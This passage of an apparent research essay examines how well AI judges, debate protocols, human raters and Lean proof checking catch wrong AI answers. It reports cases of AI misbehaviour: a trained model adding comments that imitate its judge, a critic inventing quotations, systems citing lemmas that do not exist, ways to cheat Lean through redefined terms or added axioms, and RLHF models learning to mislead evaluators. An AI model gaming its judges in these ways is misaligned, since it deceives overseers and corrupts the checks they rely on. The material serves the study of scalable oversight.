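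A majority vote amplifies whatever most judges believe. If most of them would accept a particular wrong answer, the vote makes its acceptance more likely. But the vote may do the same for correct answers, so its effect on precision depends on which kind gains more. Write F₁ and T₁ for the shares of wrong and correct answers that one judge accepts, and Fₖ and Tₖ for the shares that a majority of k judges accepts. Iyengar proves that the vote lowers precision exactly when

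Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

that is, when it raises false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. (The result is about the precision for a single task, which is also the limit on repeated sampling.)

Iyengar gives an example in which adding judges can lower or raise precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, even though the wrong answers stay the same. In the example, 60% of wrong answers have a 75% chance of fooling each judge, and the rest have a 5% chance. One judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, and a very large panel accepts 60%. Of all answers, 40% are correct. If 90% of the correct answers always pass and the other 10% never do, the panel accepts the same correct answers as one judge, and precision falls from 56% to 50%. If every correct answer instead has a 60% chance of passing each judge, a very large panel accepts all of them, and precision rises from 46% to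 53%.

Both cases occurred in the real data. On MATH-500, going from one verdict to a majority of nine multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 1.052 and of correct answers by only 1.026. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 0.75 and of correct answers by 1.07.

The harm on MATH-500 was very small, though. Voting lowered the precision on 61% of the problems, but the average over all problems stayed at 72%. On GPQA the average rose from 57% to 64%. So the eight extra verdicts helped only on GPQA, and developers would have to try a panel on questions with known answers to find out whether it helps.

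### How many independent votes a panel contains

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models had to say whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 human readers had chosen. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

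Kohli measures the overlap by the number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.6.

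The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Cleverer ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate models more weight, closed at most 11% of that gap, even when Kohli allowed methods that used the right answers. Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked, since 29 of the 319 were wrong.

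Some of these shared errors may have been reasonable readings, because the test deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed. But the models also shared a clear bias toward seeing contradictions. When all nine were wrong, half of their verdicts were "contradiction" for pairs in which most people saw none. The panel did little better on a task with only two possible answers, where it was worth 2.5 votes.

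Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that more accurate models made more similar errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

A vote can also discard a correct answer that some of the models have found. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Counting votes could not recover the correct answers that were outvoted, but a model in the minority might have been able to show the others what was wrong with the popular choice.

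### A critic who locates the error

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to do this. Two systems argue over a question in short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In many later experiments the judge is a weaker AI model, which stands in for people overseeing systems more capable than themselves.

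Debate could make a limited judge much more reliable because a long argument often depends on every step. Random spot checks will usually miss a single wrong line among 1,000, but a critic who knows where it is can point to it. If the judge cannot assess that line in isolation, the critic can ask the other side to defend one half of the argument, then half of that, and so on, which narrows 1,000 lines to one in ten rounds.

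*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an AI system writes a large change to a program, and a critic claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The system goes through the function step by step to show that it works. The critic objects to a single step, which relies on a software library, and the system quotes the library's documentation. The critic replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge can then settle the dispute by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the code.

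A correct argument has no false step, so any accusation against it should fail when the judge checks it. Ideally, then, a critic that can find the errors in wrong arguments lowers the false-accept rate without lowering the true-accept rate.

### Errors that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports tests of debate in which both the debaters and the judges were people. They debated physics problems, and the judges had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters could often make an argument that both sides knew contained a mistake but neither could locate it. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

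Their simplest illustration uses a very large product of two primes. The Miller-Rabin test can show that this number is composite without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that the product has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot tell which, because knowing which would help to factor the number.

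They also show how to build such an argument for any false statement F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these claims is false, because "A implies F" is true only if A is false. With two more uncertain statements, B and C, the debater can split each claim again:

| If the facts are | The only false claim is |
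|---|---|
| A false, B true | B implies A |
| A false, B false | (B implies A) implies A |
| A true, C true | C implies (A implies F) |
| A true, C false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

A critic who doesn't know whether A, B and C are true can only say that one of the four claims is false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random will find it correct 99.9% of the time.

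If the judge rejects every long argument that the critic says contains an error somewhere, a dishonest critic can get correct arguments rejected too. Correct and flawed arguments look alike to the judge, because both are complicated and almost every step that anyone checks turns out to be right. A judge who treats all such arguments the same way will therefore either accept many false ones or reject many true ones.

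Barnes and Christiano didn't think the number example would cause trouble in practice. The honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor proves little. The physics arguments were more worrying because they looked like honest ones. Honest arguments were also long, and some depended on so many steps that the judge had to be at least 99% sure of each. An honest debater might recognise a suspicious argument from experience but be unable to explain the suspicion to a layperson.

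They concluded that debate can still be trusted when an argument is either short enough that random checks would find an error or robust enough to hold despite a few errors.

### Making the prover find the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate in response to this problem. The critic, now called the estimator, only has to say how likely each step is to be true and no longer has to find the faulty one. The other side, the prover, then has to find a mistake in those probabilities.

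1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward that grows with the probability the estimator gave to the prover's answer.
2. The prover bets that the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and lists a few subclaims that would settle the question.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Together these imply a new probability for the original claim. The prover wins if it differs from the old one in the direction of the bet and loses if it differs in the other direction. The amount depends on the size of the difference.
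4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the two sides repeat steps 2 and 3 for that subclaim, with higher stakes.
5. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly, and this verdict takes the place of the new probability.

The argument with four claims shows why obfuscation stops helping the prover. The estimator can determine that exactly one claim is false but not which, so it gives each claim a 75% chance of being true and the conclusion a 0% chance. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing by comparing them. The prover can also bet that 75% is too low for one claim, winning 0.25 if the claim is true and losing 0.75 if it is false. The claim is true three times in four, so the average gain is zero. To do better, the prover would have to identify which claims are true, but the obfuscated argument works only because neither side can.

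Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this generalizes. For any strategy a dishonest prover uses, some estimator can keep the prover's average winnings from these bets close to zero while using only moderately more computation than the prover. Roughly, if the prover can tell that the estimates are too high or too low in some cases, an estimator can use the same ability to correct them. The extra computation grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can contain only a few.

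An honest prover is certain to win only if it also knows the right answer to every subclaim and the argument is stable. In a stable argument, small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number.

Suppose a conclusion rests on five true pieces of evidence and holds as long as most of them do. At least three would have to fail to overturn it. If each fails with probability ε, the average number of failures is 5ε, so three or more fail at most 5ε/3 of the time, and ρ is 5/3. If the conclusion needs all five, one failure is enough to overturn it, and ρ is 5. A long proof in which every step is essential is therefore unstable, and an honest prover with no other argument may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues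 suggest leaving mathematical claims to a computer that checks proofs.

Stability also affects how quickly a system can learn from debates. A critic that picked one of five subclaims at random in each of six rounds would find a single error about once in 15,625 debates. In prover-estimator debate with ρ at 5/3, the number of debates needed before honesty noticeably affects the rewards grows like (5/3)⁶, or about 21.

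The guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't require stability, so the method errs by rejecting good arguments, like the severe reviewer in Leike's plan. But the guarantee only holds on average over many questions, so a false answer can still win a particular debate. It also assumes that the human's verdict in the last round is right. Finally, the proof shows only that a good estimator exists. Its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, so in practice training would have to find the estimator another way, and nobody knows how reliably it would.

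The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of a subtle mistake in the definition of stability. Three other researchers found and fixed the mistake, and they are now co-authors.

### Debate experiments

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped weaker AI judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found much smaller benefits when the judge could see everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest that some of the earlier gains came from debaters quoting useful passages rather than from better checking by the judge.

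In more recent experiments, debate helped human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one of the statements didn't help, with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found the same pattern for claims about COVID-19, where debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9% and a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

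These are modest improvements. In the study by Carro and colleagues, guessing would be right half the time, so participants who had read a debate did only about eight percentage points better than chance. A judge who is right 58% of the time would still accept many convincing falsehoods.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges brought no significant gain. When a panel of similar AI judges discussed a debate, a lone dissenter gave up a right answer more often than it corrected a wrong one. The reverse was true on panels of different models, so variety had some value.

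Elasky and colleagues tested what a critic needs to be useful. A strong model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged the solutions. In some runs the strong model only defended its solution, while in others a critic could also agree or disagree with it. The critic made the judge clearly more accurate in three of five model pairings. In those three, it lowered the judge's false-accept rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the true-accept rate.

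The critics in these three pairings were better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked what the critics said. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge became less careful. Without a critic, one judge worked through the solution itself in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts, but with one it did so in only 16 to 31%. With only five pairings, it is hard to separate these causes from the models' general ability.

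A single statement from the critic produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Replacing the critic with a second adviser did not produce the same improvement on the programming problems, although it used more computation. The second adviser argued for an answer but did not independently check the first adviser's answer.

### Training against a critic

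A judge faces a harder test when another system trains against it and can learn its weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker Gemini model accepted its solutions. In some runs, a critic first attacked the solution within a word limit. The model that wrote the solutions also played the critic, and in that role it received a higher reward the less the judge believed the solution.

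| Reward based on | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critic | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Without the critic, accuracy soon fell from its peak while the judge's approval kept rising. The model had learned to add comments that imitated the judge or the critic, and 60% of the way through training almost every solution contained them. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two extra percentage points, because developers who don't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

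The critic also learned to mislead. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, it came to attack nearly all of them, since only attacks earned a reward. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, although Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from replies without training. A false criticism that the judge believes is also a convincing falsehood, and it can prevent a correct solution from being rewarded.

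In all of these runs, the judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share that favoured the solution. Eight verdicts from one judge didn't stop the model from learning to exploit it, whereas adding one critic kept the judge accurate for much longer. Kenton and colleagues don't fully understand why, but the critics often pointed out steps the solver had skipped or failed to justify. More votes can correct errors on which the judges differ, but removing the wrong answers that fool all of them requires new information about where the errors are, in a form the judge can check.

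## AI proofs of open mathematical problems

AI systems have settled major open problems in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call AI's solution of this and two other well-studied problems a watershed. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample, found with Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions.

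AI systems also write wrong proofs that look right. The judge of such a proof can be another AI model, a mathematician from a neighbouring field, a specialist, or a computer that examines every step. Researchers can therefore count how many proofs are still accepted as the judge gets stricter.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom's website collects more than a thousand problems left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, Google DeepMind gave the 700 problems then marked as open to Aletheia, an AI system that writes a proof, criticises it with an AI verifier that works in ordinary language, and revises it. Mathematicians then graded the answers that passed the verifier. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how many answers remained at each stage.

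| Stage | Answers left |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| The AI verifier considered the answer potentially correct | 212 |
| Mathematicians reached a clear verdict | 200 |
| The proof was valid on some reading of the problem | 63 |
| The proof solved the problem as Erdős meant it | 13 |
| Nobody had found an earlier solution | 4 |

Of the 200 graded answers, 137 (68.5%) had fundamental flaws. The verifier's precision was therefore 31.5% if any valid proof counts as correct, and 6.5% if the proof must also solve the intended problem. By the stricter standard, it let through about 14 wrong answers for each right one. Step 1 of the counting argument holds here, but the ratio is far below the 2022 estimate of 2^100 to one.

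Nobody graded the answers to the other 488 problems. If all of those answers were wrong, the verifier accepted 22% of the invalid proofs (137 of 625), and acceptance multiplied the odds that a proof was valid by 4.6. The verifier did worse if it rejected some valid proofs or if Aletheia gave no answer to some problems. One likely reason for this weak result is that Aletheia revises its proofs in response to the verifier, which removes the errors the verifier detects and leaves the ones it misses.

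Fifty of the 63 valid proofs solved a problem that Erdős hadn't meant to pose, often a trivial one. Usually Aletheia had misinterpreted a technical term, because nobody had supplied the definitions from Bloom's site. In other cases the site, or Erdős himself, had left out a condition.

The high share of misreadings among the valid proofs doesn't imply that Aletheia misread most problems. Suppose it misread one problem in ten, and solved 2% of those it read correctly and 70% of those it misread. Out of 700 problems, it would then solve about 13 as intended and 49 in the wrong sense, almost exactly matching the actual results. These rates are invented, but they show why a search for solutions to hard problems tends to turn up misreadings, which can make a hard problem easy to solve.

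Nine of the 13 remaining answers were not new either. In five cases Aletheia had found a published solution, and in four it seems to have rediscovered one. The team had earlier counted nine new solutions, but the count fell to four as they searched the literature and consulted other experts. The search took more work than checking the proofs. OpenAI had the same difficulty in October 2025, when an executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found existing papers that Bloom didn't know about.

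The human judges were not perfectly reliable either. One proof relied on "standard comparison theorems". Four of five mathematicians accepted this step, but the fifth considered it too loose, and they still disagreed after discussing it. In the end, Feng and colleagues used a different proof of the same result.

### The First Proof problems

Many Erdős problems are vaguely worded, and nobody knows in advance which ones can feasibly be solved. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) avoided the second difficulty by posing ten research questions whose solutions they had found but not published. They released the questions on 5 February 2026 and the solutions on 13 February. They did not grade answers, so the companies that took part had to find their own judges.

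OpenAI attempted all ten questions with an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least five of the answers had a high chance of being correct. The company at first thought its answer to problem 2 was also probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

Google DeepMind entered two versions of Aletheia. Both answered the same six questions and returned no solution to the other four. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system solved all six, but this counts only the better of the two answers to each question, which experts chose. Experts judged nine of the 12 answers correct, including one that only five of seven experts accepted. That is a precision of 75%, compared with 31.5% in December, counting answers that were correct on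 any valid reading of the question. Both the system and the questions had changed, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from better proofs.

One of the three failures was a good example of a convincing falsehood. The proof used the Euler characteristic, a whole number calculated from a shape. If a symmetry swaps all the points of a shape in pairs, this number should be even, because it is twice the number for the shape with each pair merged into one point. This rule requires the shape to be finite in a suitable sense, and the proof applied it without that condition. The people who set the problem had identified this fallacy in their comments, published with the solutions.

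Before Google submitted the proof, an AI reviewer called it fixable and rewrote it, but the fatal error remained. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a checking system based on GPT-5.4 on the same proof. The model had difficulty stating exactly what was wrong, partly because counterexamples are hard to find online. An assumption that specialists in the field take for granted could also easily distract it. So a checker that can find errors in general may still point to the wrong place in a particular proof.

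In June the organisers ran a second round of ten problems themselves, with 30 experts as referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts graded 39 anonymous answers from four AI systems, which together solved seven of the ten problems. One system, ProofCouncil, submitted nine answers. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that six passed, one needed major revisions and two failed.

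The referees often found that an AI system had given the routine parts of an argument in great detail but little detail on the hardest steps. On one problem, two systems based their proofs on lemmas (intermediate results) that they credited to published papers, but the papers didn't contain them. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of these lemmas. Another was so strong that even a slightly weaker version would settle an open conjecture.

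This pattern makes random spot checks even less useful than they would be if errors were equally likely anywhere in a proof. A referee who reads lines at random will mostly see careful routine work and may become more confident in the proof. A specialist who goes straight to the difficult step is much more likely to find the error, but specialists have little time. Harvard FAS quotes Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, as saying that a main finding was how hard the answers were to check.

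A third set followed in October, with a penalty for wrong answers. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven. Every answer from a system based on a freely downloadable model contained major errors. Siege, which used Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists three of its five answers as correct. Declining half the problems therefore didn't make Siege's other answers reliable, though five answers are too few to estimate its precision.

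### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contained solutions to, or partial progress on, 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 problems fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error.

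The three withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4% of the 722, but that would be the error rate only if readers had checked every manuscript in a day and found every error. The First Proof organisers needed 30 experts for two days to review 39 answers. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would take one expert about 1,100 working days. Three wrong manuscripts would suggest an error rate of 10% if readers had thoroughly checked 30 by the time of the withdrawals, or 1% if they had checked 300.

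Readers also don't choose manuscripts at random. They may start with famous problems or with results that seem suspicious. If one sign error had spread to all three manuscripts, the three withdrawals count as only one discovery. Counting withdrawals also misses faulty proofs that can be repaired. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 other proofs that had needed repairs, and they consider such repairs normal for new mathematics.

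A random sample would give a much better estimate. Specialists could referee 50 of the roughly 400 manuscripts that came without proof code. Even if they found no errors, a true error rate of up to about 6% would still be plausible.

OpenAI reported no progress on about 3,600 problems. If the model wrote a wrong solution to each of them and OpenAI's checks accepted 1% of these, about 36 of the published results would be wrong. Nobody outside the company knows the real false-accept rate.

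### What Lean checks

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. A program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms or from results the kernel has already checked. Nobody can get the kernel to accept a proof by calling a difficult step standard or by citing a paper that doesn't contain the result.

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes a mathematician who submitted a paper to a journal and was advised to write the proof in Lean first. AI coding agents did most of the typing over several months, and the work showed exactly where the proof failed. A proof by Alpöge, by contrast, passed Lean's check in full. Within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt it on their own computers and several independently written checkers had accepted it. The Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops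 Lean then certified that both the proof and the statement were correct.

An AI system could still try to cheat by proving a theorem that merely resembles the conjecture, redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, adding the conjecture as an axiom, or switching off part of the checking. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore used a program called Comparator, which compares the statement and all its definitions with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. People then have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment it runs in, but not the AI system.

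A judge like this has a false-accept rate of practically zero. By the odds rule, almost every proof it accepts is valid, however rarely the system writes a valid one. Repeated sampling is also safe, because more attempts can only increase the chance of success.

Adamczewski and Bloom put this into practice with 68 conjectures from Bloom's website, chosen for their interest and difficulty. Five AI models each had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, at an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution, and the other four models settled none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra settled three more. The results over all attempts were:

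| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every choice of members has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. If a set of n numbers starts at 1 and doubles each time, its largest number is 2^(n−1). Erdős conjectured that no such set could have a largest number smaller than this by more than a constant factor. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the largest number can be smaller than any given fraction of 2^n if n is large enough.

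Astra also made 172 unsuccessful attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, and none led to a false claim of success. If each attempt had ended in a wrong proof, a judge that accepted 22% of wrong proofs, as Aletheia's verifier did at best, would have passed about 38 of them, more than the 14 real solutions in the table.

Lean also rejects correct arguments that nobody has translated into its language. Even a short argument may depend on published results that are missing from Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and the AI system then has to prove those results first. The scores may therefore greatly understate how many problems the models could solve with ordinary written proofs.

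Some other tests of open problems ask for an object that a program can check, such as a formula or a graph, instead of a formal proof. This makes the judge fallible again. In HorizonMath, for example, a formula can pass by matching a known value to many decimal places, which is good evidence that it is right but not proof.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but that statement may not express the question mathematicians asked. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, warn that a translation into a formal language can compile, and even be provable, yet still change the meaning of the original.

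An invented mistake in a real problem shows how easily this could happen. The Erdős–Straus conjecture is one of the 68 in *FrontierMath Erdős*, and none of Astra's attempts settled it. It claims that for every whole number n above 2, there are three different positive whole numbers x, y and z such that

4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z

For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Suppose someone enters the conjecture's formula in Lean with whole-number division, which drops the remainder. Then 4/5, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 are all 0. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 work for every n above 4, because both sides are 0, and 1, 2 and 3 work when n is 3 or 4, because both sides are 1. Lean would accept this as a complete proof, and the formula would look just like the one in the conjecture.

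A real example is Erdős problem 741, part of which depends on the meaning of "density". The density of a set of whole numbers is the limit, as N grows, of the share of numbers up to N that are in the set. This limit may not exist, so mathematicians also define an upper density, roughly the highest level the share keeps returning to, and a lower density, roughly the lowest. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open. Lean can check a proof of any of these versions, but the check doesn't show which version Erdős meant.

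Translating a problem carefully doesn't help if the original statement is wrong. Erdős problem 75 asks for an infinite network that needs a certain infinite number of colours if no two linked points may share a colour. In a 1995 paper, Erdős left out the condition that the network should have no more points than colours. The website copied the paper accurately, and Aletheia solved the problem as written. Feng and colleagues discovered the omission only after consulting outside experts. The solution was far from trivial, so it gave less reason for suspicion than a trivial solution to a famous problem would have.

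Vaguely worded problems cause similar trouble. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the first Erdős problem that AI solved on its own with no earlier solution known. Lean checked the proof, but the wording on the Erdős Problems website was so vague that people still had to work out what Erdős meant.

These errors are easier to prevent than errors in proofs. A formal statement is often only a few lines long, and people can agree on it before any AI system starts searching for a proof, then use it for every attempt. *FrontierMath Erdős* took 50 of its 68 statements from an existing public collection, and Bloom reviewed the other 18.

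The danger is greater when an AI system writes both the statement and the proof. If it tries several translations and keeps one it can prove, it will tend to choose translations that are too easy. Suppose Lean had checked Aletheia's answers and the misreadings had carried over into the formal statements. Lean would have rejected all 137 flawed proofs and accepted the 63 valid ones. Only 21% of the accepted proofs would have solved the intended problem, compared with 6.5% of all 200 answers.

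Mathematicians still have to check the formal statements behind the new results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, all with Lean certificates. SiliconANGLE pointed out that someone still had to check each formal statement against the original problem. Leech and colleagues found complete certificates for 42% of the October results, but four days after their release nobody had confirmed that the statements matched the original problems.

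### Fields without a proof checker

Lean can be so strict because a proof's validity depends only on what is written in it. Most research also makes claims about the world. An AI system might prove in Lean that a training method produces honest models under certain assumptions, but the proof wouldn't show that real models satisfy those assumptions. A human reader would have to judge that, which is much harder than checking whether a formula uses the right kind of division.

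Results from before any formal check are therefore a better guide to other fields. On the Erdős problems, an AI verifier that read ordinary language had a precision of 31.5% at most, and human experts had to find the flawed proofs. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra was getting seven of ten research problems right in ordinary language. This supports the reply that real systems don't search uniformly, since a good generator can produce mostly correct answers without a perfect judge. But models can train on proofs that Lean has checked, and progress may be slower in fields without such exact feedback.

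Mathematicians also tend to agree about what a proof contains. Feng and colleagues found that when seven experts split five to two over one of Aletheia's First Proof answers, none claimed it contained an error. They disagreed about how much detail a publishable proof needs. By contrast, before discussion, the safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed on which proposal was better barely more often than chance. In a field like theirs, no program would remove flawed arguments first, so the same reviewers would receive both those and sound arguments about the wrong question.

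## Answers trained to win human approval

Most of what people ask AI systems for, such as advice, summaries and explanations, comes with neither tests nor a proof checker. For this kind of work, developers often train models on human approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. People compare pairs of a language model's answers and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices and express them as a score.
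3. They train the language model to write answers that score highly.

People couldn't read every answer that training produces, so the reward model scores the answers instead. It learns people's mistakes along with their good judgement, and makes some mistakes of its own.

Some false answers would certainly convince a human judge, but the counting argument holds only if training also finds them. Researchers can test this on questions with known answers by checking whether approval rises faster than correctness during training.

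### More approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic study of this kind with human evaluators. In their reading task, taken from the QuALITY collection, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

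In the programming task, taken from the APPS benchmark, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests that came with the problem, 34 on average. In both tasks, evaluators earned more money for correct judgments, and nobody told them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

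The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on this task and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
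|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False-accept rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. Together with the changes in approval and in the error rate, this shows that nearly all of the added approval went to convincing falsehoods. The share of answers that were wrong but accepted must have risen by 9.3 percentage points, and the share that were correct and accepted by only 0.1 points. The programming figures give almost the same split.

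After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were right about only 41.5% of its answers, which is worse than random guessing.

Before training, the reading model often defended wrong answers badly, sometimes starting with one choice and ending with the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. The programming model wrote more tangled code after training, which evaluators found hard to read, so they relied more on their own tests. On one problem, the untrained model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the full tests, but an evaluator could easily see the mistake in a short, clearly named function. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full tests, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

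Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers instead of human approval. These models became more accurate, and their mistakes fooled people far less often than the mistakes of models trained for approval. But approval rose only slightly or even fell, partly because the training didn't reward the reading model for explaining its answers well. Approval can therefore be a poor measure of improvement, whether it rises or falls.

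### A reward model that never saw the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran part of the reading experiment and describe serious problems with it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training code had cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, which by their estimate left too little information to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward model received none of the passage.

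They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Wen and colleagues replied that the information was missing by design, since real evaluators often can't check everything either. That is true of some evaluators, but a reward model without the passage is an extreme case, because it can score how good an argument sounds but has almost no way to detect whether it is true. Step 2 of the counting argument assumes an evaluator like this, whose scores don't favor correct answers among those that look right.

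The problem was milder in the programming experiment, where about a third of the task descriptions were cut short. A limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that experiment or repeat the human evaluations, and they tested only the general reward model. The original study is therefore good evidence that people can be misled by what a model learns from a judge who cannot check the facts, but much weaker evidence of how often RLHF has this effect when the judge can check them.

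### What a high score says about quality

A simple model shows when selecting for approval should help. Write the judge's score as the answer's true quality plus an error:

score = quality + error

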